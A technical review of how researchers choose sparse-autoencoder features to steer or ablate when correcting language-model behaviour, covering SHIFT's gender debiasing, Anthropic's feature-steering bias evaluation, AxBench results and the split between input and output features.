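# Choosing which internal features to steer when correcting a language model's behaviour

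## What features are and why one has to choose among them

Feature steering is a way to correct a language model's behaviour without retraining it. Researchers turn one or more of the model's internal features up or down while it runs, which changes the text it produces. A feature is a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers that people treat as one unit of meaning or function. For example, one feature is active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and another on bugs in computer code. Some papers call features "latents". Most features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained to break the model's internal activity into parts.

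For example, to stop a model from flattering its users, one would find the features that produce the flattery and turn them down. Finding them is the hard part, because a dictionary can hold millions of features, a few hundred can be active on a single word, and many of those active when a model misbehaves do not contribute to the misbehaviour.

### Activations and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes what one layer does to the vector $h_t$ of the token at position $t$ as a pair of additions:

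$$h_t \;\to\; h_t + A_t + M_t .$$

The term $A_t$ comes from attention and brings in information from other tokens. The term $M_t$ comes from an MLP, a small feed-forward network that works on each token's vector separately. (Real models also rescale the vector, which the formula leaves out.) The vector's value at one layer for one token is called an activation, written $h$ from here on. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by its unembedding matrix to get one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token.

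Since the layers communicate by addition, one layer can record a fact by adding a fixed vector, and a later layer can pick the fact up by measuring how far $h$ extends along that vector. The linear representation hypothesis holds that models store meaningful concepts this way, as directions. A second idea, the superposition hypothesis, explains how a vector of a few thousand numbers could hold far more concepts than it has coordinates: the directions only need to be almost perpendicular. The price is interference. Suppose two features are active, with strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$, and their directions stand at an angle $\theta$ to each other. Measuring $h$ along the first direction then gives

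$$s_1 + s_2\cos\theta .$$

Here $s_1$ is the value we want and $s_2\cos\theta$ is noise, which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. Each additional active feature adds another noise term, so the noise stays small as long as few features are active at once. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic based their work on both hypotheses and found them useful in practice, but acknowledged that the theory had seen little testing.

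### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE learns the directions from data. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature activities, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

$$a = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i a_i d_i .$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of feature $i$. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so $a_i$ is never negative. The vector $d_i$ is the feature's decoder direction, which is what the feature contributes to the activation when it is active. Training minimises

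$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i a_i\|d_i\| .$$

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises features in proportion to their total activity, so the SAE learns to represent each activation with few features.

The sparsity penalty is why individual directions can be meaningful. Without it, one could rotate a pair of directions within their plane, adjust the activities to match, and get an equally good reconstruction, so there would be no reason to interpret one direction rather than another. If the data tend to involve only one of the two directions at a time, most rotations make the activities less sparse, and the penalty rules them out. But as Zhao points out, no amount of training on reconstruction can separate two features that always occur together. Experiments must therefore test the features an SAE proposes.

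*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) lists a dictionary of 131,000 features for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 32 times the width of that model's activations. Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the activations rebuilt from them accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never fired over ten million tokens, and only about 60% of London boroughs had a feature, although the model could name them all. Larger dictionaries also tend to divide one concept among several similar features, which is called feature splitting. A search for the feature behind a behaviour may therefore find none or several.

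### Changing a feature while the model runs

The simplest intervention adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation:

$$h' = h + c\cdot d .$$

The number $c$ is the steering strength, and a negative $c$ pushes the model away from the feature. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) steer this way at every token.

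Clamping instead holds the feature at a chosen value $\tau$, whatever its activity $a$ would have been. Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, write the edit as

$$h' = h + (\tau - a)\,d .$$

Ablation, which removes the feature's contribution, uses the same formula with a particular $\tau$. Zero ablation sets $\tau = 0$. Mean ablation sets $\tau$ to the feature's average activity, on the reasoning that a feature that is normally somewhat active should return to its usual level rather than zero. All of these edits change $h$ directly instead of replacing it with the SAE's reconstruction, so whatever the SAE failed to capture stays in place.

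Subtracting a fixed amount of a feature changes even the tokens where the feature is inactive, whereas ablating it does not. If a feature has activity 3 on one token and 0 on the next, zero ablation removes $3d$ from the first and leaves the second unchanged. Steering with $c=-3$ removes $3d$ from both, which leaves the second token with a negative amount of the feature.

The effect of steering a feature depends heavily on the strength used. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting effects, and worked mostly between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum. At 10 times its maximum, the Golden Gate Bridge feature made the model describe itself as the bridge. At around 100 times, features typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated endlessly. Wang and colleagues tuned the strength for each feature so that no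 more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

### Reading a direction as words

The logit lens gives a quick idea of what a feature does to the output. It skips the layers that remain and passes a vector straight to the unembedding. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, apply it to a feature's decoder direction:

$$\ell(d) = W_{\text{unembed}}^{\top}\,\text{LN}(d),$$

where LN is the model's final normalisation step. The tokens with the highest scores are those whose own unembedding vectors point most nearly the same way as $d$. For one feature in Google's Gemma 2, the top five are all forms of the word "hair".

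The method's weakness is that the layers it skips may transform the direction into something else before it reaches the output. This problem is worst early in a model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) applies this method to whole activations of GPT-Neo-2.7B on a sample passage and finds no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

### Why nobody tries them all

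A full test of one feature means steering with it, generating answers, and having an LLM judge (a language model with a grading rubric) score them. Wang and colleagues had 2.1 million features and 44 test prompts, so testing every feature at a single strength, with one answer per prompt, would have required more than 92 million graded answers. They tested 1,000 features. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, typically work with a dictionary of 2 million features. They rule out even the less compute-intensive test of ablating each feature and checking how the probability of an existing answer changes. That test requires no new text, but it requires a separate run of the model for every feature.

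Steering every suspicious feature at once does not remove the need to choose, because each added direction moves the activation further from the values that later layers received in training. Even one feature can sometimes do harm. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, steered Gemma-3-12B with single features that had ranked highest on a set of reasoning texts. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6% with one feature, to 20.2% with another and to 33.3% with a third. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the first feature probably disrupted the model's ability to give an answer at all as well as its reasoning. The experiment was small, but *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) cites earlier safety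 work with the same pattern, in which the targeted behaviour improved but unrelated abilities got worse.

So researchers first have to narrow down the candidate features, using four kinds of evidence. The easiest to obtain is the feature's label, a short description that a person or a language model writes after looking at the texts on which the feature is most active. Writing a label requires no examples of the misbehaviour, but the label mostly describes what activates the feature.

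The activation difference is how much more active a feature is in one set of texts or models than in another, for instance in toxic comments than in polite ones. Some rankings instead compare how often the feature is active. Others use the mutual information between the feature's activity and the behaviour, as one of the baselines in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) does.

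Attribution uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as a feature's activation changes, to estimate how much each feature contributed to a given output. One backward pass through the model covers every feature, so attribution is practical in cases where ablation would take too much compute.

A trial intervention changes the feature and measures the result. It can be a full round of generating and grading, or as little as one run on a neutral prompt, as with Arad and colleagues' output score.

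### Active during the behaviour, or a cause of it

An invented example shows why the choice of evidence matters. A model gives bad answers to 40% of a set of prompts. Feature A is active in 95% of the bad answers and feature B in 60%. Anyone ranking features by activity would pick A. But when researchers ablate A, the model still gives bad answers to 40% of the prompts, and when they ablate B, the figure drops to 12%. Perhaps A responds to a topic that the bad answers share. (B's removal eliminates 70% of the bad answers although B is active in only 60% of them. That is possible if the 60% counts activity in the answer alone and the ablation covers the prompt too.)

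This also happens in real models. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prompted Gemma-2-9B with "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a statistical ranking put first barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the edit to the activation was only a quarter as large, which shows that this feature had been suppressing the right answer.

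This example was picked after the fact, but the wider results agree with it. Across four models, gradient-based predictions got the direction of an ablation's effect right in 91–97% of the cases where there was any effect. Predictions from a linear probe, a regression of the output on the feature's activity, were right in 17–35%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the probe because it read only the last token, and so missed features active earlier in the prompt, and because a prediction of no change counted as an error.

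More observation cannot always show which internal quantity a model's output depends on. Guo and colleagues give a toy case with two internal quantities that are always equal, where the output depends only on the second. Regressing the output on the first gives a perfect fit with slope 1, yet changing the first has no effect on the output. The two quantities are equal throughout the data, so only an intervention can distinguish them.

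Templeton and colleagues found a similar gap in 2024. They asked Claude 3 Sonnet to complete a sentence about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers were among the five whose ablation had the largest effects, but they ranked only 97th and 70th by activity. Across this prompt and one other, ablation effects had a correlation of about 0.81 with attribution and 0.12 with activity. Two prompts are a small sample, and the team called the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked.

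Features that help predict an error are also a poor guide to fixing it. In multiple-choice tests by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, classifiers using feature activity distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They then chose features by their predictive value and their alignment with the answer scores, and changed them one at a time in the question and the answer options. This corrected 0.189% of the wrong answers, compared with 0.058% for randomly chosen active features. Although that is about three times the random rate, it is too low to be a useful repair, at least for single features in the two small models they studied.

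Saying that a feature causes a behaviour can mean that it is necessary, so that the behaviour disappears without it, or that it is sufficient, so that adding it produces the behaviour. Ablation tests for necessity and steering tests for sufficiency. In the invented example, B is necessary for most of the bad answers but not all, since 12% remain, and nothing yet shows that it is sufficient. A's failure in the ablation test is not conclusive, because a second feature may carry the same information and take over when A is removed. In that case, only removing both would show an effect. A positive steering result is not conclusive either, because steering hard along a direction can cause a behaviour that normally arises in some other way. Either result may also fail to carry over to new prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites cases in which steering had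 the opposite of its intended effect on some inputs.

Wang and colleagues look for features that produce the bad behaviour when added to a well-behaved model and reduce it when subtracted from a misbehaving one. The subtraction test comes close to testing whether a feature is necessary for the behaviour, but subtraction also acts on tokens where the feature was never active. A feature can therefore pass because subtracting it pushes the model away from the behaviour, even if it played no part in producing it. Such a feature may be good enough for someone who only wants the behaviour to stop.

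## Removing gender and social bias: features chosen by reading what they represent

In 2024, two groups of researchers tried to remove social bias from a model by choosing features for their meaning. One group first narrowed the dictionary to features that affected the output, then had a person read what those features represented. The other group chose features directly from their labels. Both worked with models that are now long out of date, but their approaches are still the obvious ones to try.

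### A classifier that had learned gender

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to tell nurses from professors by their biographies. The biographies came from Bias in Bios, a dataset that records each person's profession and gender. The team used only male professors and female nurses for training, so the training labels matched gender as well as profession, and the classifier could get a perfect score by learning either one or a mix of both.

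The classifier was a linear function of the activations of Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters. The 2025 version of *Sparse Feature Circuits* added Google's Gemma-2-2B.

The team tested the classifier on a balanced set of equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses to find out what it had learned. The Pythia classifier predicted the right profession for 61.9% of them. Its predictions matched the person's gender (counting "nurse" as "woman" and "professor" as "man") 87.4% of the time, whereas predictions unrelated to gender would match 50% of the time. Since the four groups are the same size, these figures imply that the classifier was correct for roughly 99% of the male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the female professors and male nurses.

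### Finding the features that matter to the classifier

The team's correction is called SHIFT, for Spurious Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It starts with a search for features that affect the classifier. For Pythia, the team had trained SAEs on the embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) and on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. That makes 19 dictionaries with about 620,000 features in all. The effect of a feature with activity $a$ on the classifier's error for a biography $x$ is

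$$\text{IE}(a;x) = m(x \mid a=0) - m(x), \qquad m(x) = -\log C(y\mid x),$$

where $C(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label $y$. If zeroing a feature lowers this probability from 0.9 to 0.6, the effect is $\log(0.9/0.6)\approx 0.41$. The team estimated these effects with gradients instead of ablating the features one at a time, averaged them over the biographies, and kept the features whose effect was large in either direction.

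The surviving features and the connections between them form what Marks and colleagues call a sparse feature circuit, meaning a small part of the network that accounts for a behaviour. A circuit can also include error terms, which stand for whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct. To check that such circuits deserve the name, the team measured their faithfulness on a grammar task in which the model had to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are":

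$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m$ is the model's preference for the correct verb, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit set to its average, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well alone as the whole model. About 100 features and error terms were enough to explain most of Pythia's performance, and about 500 were enough for Gemma. (The team left the first third of each circuit out of this test, because early features tend to respond to specific words that the test sentences did not share.)

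Small circuits of this kind can be readable. One for sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees has" contained features that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others that detect where the relative clause begins and ends, and others that promote the matching verb form. But this circuit, with 86 nodes, had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so it left most of the behaviour unexplained.

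### Reading them and removing them

For the profession classifier, the search produced 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. It could not separate gender features from profession features, because both predict the label perfectly in the training data. In the second step, the researchers therefore examined every feature by looking at the texts on which it was most active and the words it made more or less likely. They judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to the task. A typical irrelevant feature promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. The researchers never used gender labels or biographies that broke the link between gender and profession.

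The third step sets the irrelevant features to zero. The optional fourth step retrains the linear classifier on the same biased biographies, using activations from the edited model.

Marks and colleagues compared the results with those of several alternatives. One removes the same number of random SAE features. Another, concept bottleneck probing, trains a classifier whose only inputs are an activation's similarities to a list of concept vectors. Two "skylines" use gender labels, which SHIFT does not use, to pick the features or neurons that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced set. The "oracle" is a classifier trained on balanced data. All figures below are percentages on the balanced set, and "worst group" is the profession accuracy for the lowest-scoring of the four groups.

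| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
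| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Neuron skyline | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Feature skyline | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Oracle | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

In Pythia, ablation produced most of the improvement, and the classifier matched the oracle after retraining. The features chosen by human readers did as well as the feature skyline on overall accuracy and better on the worst group, although the skyline used the gender labels.

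In Gemma, ablation removed the classifier's dependence on gender but left its accuracy on profession at 76%, well below the concept bottleneck's. Retraining raised it to 95%. Since retraining changes only the linear classifier, the information about profession must have survived in the activations, and the old classifier no longer fitted them. Retraining on biased data could easily have brought the bias back, but agreement with gender rose by less than one point. Ablation had therefore probably removed most of the gender information that a linear classifier could use.

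### An easy test

Words like "she" and "his" make gender unusually easy to detect in a biography. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, tests how much of the result depends on such words. Ten of the 55 Pythia features came from the embeddings, where no layer has yet combined information from different tokens, so a feature can only reflect which token is present. Ablating those ten alone gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Ablating the other 45 gave 84%, and much lower accuracy on the worst group (58.5%, compared with 72.3% for the ten).

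Anyone who only wanted a fair classifier could have done without features, by deleting a list of words from the training biographies and using an early layer of the model. In the post, a classifier on layer 1 of Pythia reached 93.7% after pronouns and gendered titles were deleted. On layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used, deletion gave only 86.5%, so SHIFT with retraining still had an advantage at that layer.

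The post concludes that the dataset is a poor test and that SHIFT may well be sound. A harder test would involve a distinction with no telltale words, such as whether a reward model (a model that scores answers during training) rewards correctness or flattery.

### Steering Claude 3 Sonnet by label

In the second experiment, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), the researchers chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet by their automatically written labels, without a causal search. The features came from the dictionary of 34 million that Templeton and colleagues had trained. The list in the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus, 2024) includes age stereotypes, sexist beliefs, racism, political neutrality and opposition to abortion, and less obvious choices such as agreement, refusal and Asian food.

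The team steered with one feature at a time, throughout the prompt and the answer, at strengths ("steering factors") from −20 to 20. To measure bias, they used BBQ, a set of questions that tests whether a model relies on stereotypes across nine kinds of social bias. They added multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. To measure general ability, they used MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, and PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research.

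Steering between −5 and 5 did little damage to scores on MMLU and PubMedQA, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The researchers were surprised that the same range held for all 29 features on MMLU and for most of them on PubMedQA. They called it the "sweet spot" and measured bias only within it.

Steering some features had roughly the effect expected from their labels. As the steering factor rose from −5 to 5, the feature for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and the feature for left-wing politics reduced it by 47%.

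Turning the feature labelled "gender bias awareness" up from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, although one might expect it to make the model more careful because the feature is active in discussions of gender bias. The same change increased the age bias score by 13%, even though the label doesn't mention age and the feature is not especially active in texts about age. Someone using this feature to reduce gender bias would have to turn it down, and could not tell from the label that age bias would change even more.

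Durmus gives sample outputs that suggest why the gender score rose. Asked to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and", the model without steering offered several completions, some with "he" and some with "she". At a steering factor of 5, it gave a single completion with "she", then explained that nursing has historically been a female-dominated field. At 12, it talked about men in elementary teaching instead of completing the sentence. The feature seems to make the model bring up gender, which a benchmark for stereotyping can count as bias. That effect does not explain the change in age bias.

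The answers about immigration also changed unexpectedly. One feature represented the idea that immigrants take jobs from native workers, and turning it up from −5 to 5 changed the share of anti-immigration answers by 3.9%. The anti-abortion feature did not appear to be active in texts about immigration, yet it raised that share by 21.6%, so ranking the two features by label would have put them in the wrong order.

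The most useful features for reducing bias had labels that didn't name any social group. Turning up "neutrality and impartiality" or "multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the scores for all nine kinds of bias in BBQ. Steering with "multiple perspectives and balance" at a factor of 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% compared with no steering, while accuracy on BBQ held steady. Turning up "neutrality and impartiality" slightly lowered accuracy.

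An off-target effect doesn't always mean that someone chose the wrong feature. Durmus and the team estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples per question, so small changes may be noise. Ordinary prompts also had off-target effects. When the team told the model to hold generally pro-abortion-rights views, it chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time, compared with 51.5% when they told it to hold generally anti-abortion views. Views on abortion and immigration tend to go together in people's writing, and a model that has learned this may shift both, whether someone changes the first by prompting or by steering. Overlap between the features' directions could also contribute.

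### What the causal filter added

The causal filter may not explain SHIFT's success, because the two experiments differed in many other ways. Marks and colleagues removed dozens of features together from a classifier with two possible answers, while Anthropic added one feature at a time to a model that could write anything. Off-target effects on the classifier could show up only as lower accuracy at predicting profession, whereas Anthropic measured eleven kinds of bias and two kinds of ability.

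The filter's clearest benefit was narrowing 620,000 features to 67, which a few people could inspect by hand. It also made the intervention less likely to be wasted if they misjudged what a feature represented, because every feature on the list had some estimated effect on the classifier.

It is less clear how much the filter improved on a search through labels. The control with random features does not answer this, because most of those features are probably inactive in any given biography. A label search for words like "she" and "Mrs" would have found several of the ten embedding features, which accounted for most of the effect in Pythia. It is also unclear how much the human readers contributed. In Gemma they left only three of the 46 features in place, so removing the whole circuit unread would have been nearly the same intervention.

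Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, give a more direct comparison. They asked Gemma-2-9B to attach labels for gender or race to lists of names and professions, and labels for education to professions. Connecting a name with a gender counts as recognition, which a correction should preserve. Connecting a profession with a gender counts as a stereotype. They measured bias by how far the distribution $P$ of the model's answers was from a reference distribution $R$:

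$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,R) = \sum_c P(c)\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)} .$$

$R$ is an even split between the categories for gender and race, and follows US labour statistics for education. Shan and Mueller then ranked features in two ways, by estimated effect on the answer and by correlation with the demographic labels, and zeroed the top 100 in each layer.

For gender and race, the causal ranking worked better. Removing the features that most affected the gender labels for names reduced gender bias about professions by 6.1%, and recognition of names improved slightly. The same procedure for race reduced bias by 34.2% and lowered recognition by 2.1%. Removing the features that correlated most with race in the profession task lowered recognition by 14.5% and barely reduced the bias.

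For education, the order reversed. Removing features chosen by correlation reduced bias by about 31%, while removing features chosen by causal effect increased it by 75.5%. In the second case, the model defaulted to "bachelor's degree" whatever the profession. Some of the removed features had evidently been helping it match professions with realistic levels of education. Choosing features by their effect on the output can therefore also select ones that keep the answers sensible.

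In principle, the reading step in SHIFT solves this problem, since a person could keep the useful features. In practice, the reading might have been difficult, because the features with the largest effects were mostly active on formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language, with no explicit mention of gender or race. Someone looking for bias features by label would have missed them, and might not have known which to keep even if they were in a shortlist.

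### An automated version of SHIFT

SHIFT depends on a person's time and judgement, so it is awkward to repeat for hundreds of SAEs. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) replaced the person with an LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The judge received five texts that activated each candidate feature and the five tokens the feature most promoted, then rated how closely the feature was related to each concept. The team tuned the judge's instructions on 60 examples they had labelled. Agreement was moderate at best, at 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

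They scored an SAE by the share of the possible improvement that ablation achieved:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{abl}}-A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}}-A_{\text{base}}} ,$$

where the three terms are the accuracy after ablation, before it, and with a classifier trained directly on the intended concept. Applied to the original SHIFT results without retraining, this formula gives 0.86 for Pythia and 0.30 for Gemma.

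Scores with and without the judge had a correlation of 0.81, so the team also proposed a version with no judge, which runs in seconds. It trains a second classifier to predict the unwanted attribute, such as gender, and removes the features that contribute most to its prediction. The original experiment tested whether a person could find the gender features without gender labels. The fast version uses those labels to find the features, so it instead tests how cleanly the SAE has separated them from everything else.

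Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included the test in *SAEBench*, a standard suite of SAE benchmarks, under the name spurious correlation removal. They applied it to more than 200 SAEs, removing between 5 and 500 features and concentrating on 20, a number that a person could still inspect. They chose zero ablation over steering because pushing hard on one or two features may change a model's behaviour even when the concept is spread over many, whereas zeroing features removes a concept only if the set is complete. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a small dictionary of broad features nested inside larger ones, did best.

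That ranking now looks doubtful. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested the benchmarks and concluded that nobody should use spurious correlation removal to evaluate SAEs. When Chanin removed 500 features, scores fell as the SAEs trained. Even with 10 features removed, scores fell during training for two of four SAEs. Chanin also built artificial activations from known features to check directly how well an SAE had recovered them. When Chanin removed many features in this test, SAEs that had recovered the known features better tended to score lower.

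In Chanin's results for a larger dictionary, a widely used SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 features, removing 10 features achieved 17% of the possible improvement and removing 500 achieved 35%. This test used a single layer, whereas the original SHIFT used features from every layer. The audit examined the test as a way to compare SAEs, so it doesn't show whether a person using SHIFT on a particular classifier would get a good result.

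### Doubts about labels and strengths

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (January 2026), Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt used public tools to try to reproduce Anthropic's work on feature steering. They used Llama-3.1-8B and SAEs with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers. The basic method worked. The unsteered model continued "My favorite drink is" by writing about margaritas, and turning up a coffee feature made it write about coffee instead.

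Choosing a feature by its label was less dependable. One feature labelled "references to coffee" actually responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". When the researchers turned it down and gave the model a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". An automated label based on typical texts can easily miss this, because "coffee" is much more common than "coffin".

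Labels were also a poor guide to the differences between similar features. Layer 18 alone had five features with labels about coffee, including cafés, cultural significance, and wine and coffee as drinks. For each feature, the researchers wrote ten terms that fitted its label particularly well. Only two of the five features were the most active of the group on their own terms. On the terms for the cultural significance of coffee, three of the other four features were more active than the one with that label.

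The effect of steering could also change abruptly with strength. With a feature for the effects of coffee on health, the model's output mentioned coffee at a strength of 5, mentioned tea at 6, and had faulty grammar at 8. With a tennis feature, the sport the model named as its favourite changed from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1, and to tennis only at 2.

Ronge and colleagues also object to how Anthropic identified its sweet spot. A model may keep its MMLU score because the steering is too weak to do anything, so a stable score does not show that the feature works. This is a fair criticism of the capability test alone. But Anthropic also found large changes in bias scores and political answers within the same range, so the steering was strong enough to affect the model's answers for at least several of the 29 features.

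The coffee and tennis examples are weaker evidence than they appear. Most are single outputs of 70 tokens, generated with some randomness and one fixed seed. The model might have switched from baseball to soccer only because a small disturbance tipped it towards another likely answer. Measuring how often such failures occur would take a much larger test. Ronge and colleagues selected their examples to show that failures are easy to find, and argue that even a few should worry anyone who wants to use steering for safety. They recommend judging features more by how changing them affects the output than by which texts activate them.

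## Making a model mention a concept: features that detect and features that drive

Researchers can measure whether steering has added something to a model's behaviour more easily than whether it has removed something, as the work on bias tried to do. For example, they can check whether a steered model mentions baseball while answering an unrelated question. Steering isn't necessary for this, since one could just ask the model to mention baseball. But the task works for almost any concept, so researchers can use it to compare ways of choosing features over hundreds of examples.

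### The AxBench test

*AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark that most of this research uses. Its Concept500 dataset has 500 concepts for each layer tested. The concepts are automatically written labels for SAE features, so each one comes with a feature that should represent it. The steered model answers ten instructions per concept, five to choose the steering strength and five to calculate the score.

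An LLM judge gives each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2. The concept grade $C$ measures whether the answer brings in the concept, the instruction grade $I$ whether it relates to the request, and the fluency grade $F$ whether it reads naturally. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac1C+\frac1I+\frac1F},$$

which counts as 0 if any grade is 0.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) includes graded answers that show how this scoring works. When asked how to say "good evening" in French, the model with an alcohol feature turned up answered "Bonsoir" and then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge gave this answer 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, for an overall score of 1.5. When asked for places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, the model with a China feature turned up described Beijing. The judge gave that answer 2 for concept, 0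 for instruction and 1 for fluency, and its overall score was 0, whereas an ordinary average would have been 1.

On Gemma-2-9B, SAE features scored 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31, out of a possible 2. Prompting scored about 1.07. In this method, a second language model writes an instruction to work the concept into every answer, and the researchers put it before the request. LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights on examples of each concept, scored about 0.6.

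Prompting is a demanding baseline because developers train models to follow instructions. It is still the right comparison for getting the model to mention baseball, since anyone who wanted only that would use a prompt.

Wu and colleagues acknowledged that poor labels could account for some of the SAE features' low scores. They also tried ignoring the labels and picking, for each concept, the feature whose activity best distinguished texts containing the concept from texts without it. These better detectors scored 0.186 and 0.143 for steering, almost the same as the features chosen by label.

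Guo and colleagues found a similar gap when they regressed the model's output on each feature's activity and steered with the features that had the largest coefficients. A coefficient that predicted the effect of steering would be about equal to that effect, but the typical coefficient was 130 to 400 times as large, and 21% to 50% of the coefficients had the wrong sign, depending on the model.

### Input features and output features

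Arad and colleagues argued that SAE features did badly on AxBench partly because many of them only detect what is in the text. They call these input features, and distinguish them from output features, which push the model towards particular words. To tell the two apart, they start with the list $L$ of the 20 tokens that the logit lens assigns to a feature.

For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and collect the token in each where it peaks. If $T$ is the set of those tokens, the score is the share of them that also appear in the list:

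$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T\cap L|}{|T|}.$$

The output score requires an intervention. The model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," while the researchers turn the feature up by ten times the activity of the prompt's most active feature. They find the token in $L$ that now ranks highest among the model's predictions, and combine its rank $r$ and probability $p$ with the vocabulary size $|V|$:

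$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the factor in brackets is very close to 1 for any token that is reasonably likely to come next. The score is therefore roughly the increase in that token's probability. Few listed words are likely to follow "In my experience," without steering, so $P_{\text{unsteered}}$ is close to zero and one steered run is enough. Computing the score took six seconds per feature on average. At that rate, a dictionary of 131,000 features would take about nine days on one GPU.

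The two scores can differ widely, as they do for one feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2. Its listed tokens are all forms of "primary", and it is most active on that word, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. When the researchers turned it up moderately, the model continued "She saw a" with a sentence about a teacher. When they turned it up further, the model kept repeating "school". The feature seems to signal to later layers that the word "primary" has just appeared, and those layers predict what usually comes next.

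The "hair" feature, in layer 22, has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. At a higher strength, the model only repeated "hair".

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of each network, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. The few features that scored high on both often behaved like the "primary" feature, promoting words that usually appear with a word instead of the word itself. One feature for "contact" made the model fill a sentence with "lenses", and one for "mission" made it produce "statement".

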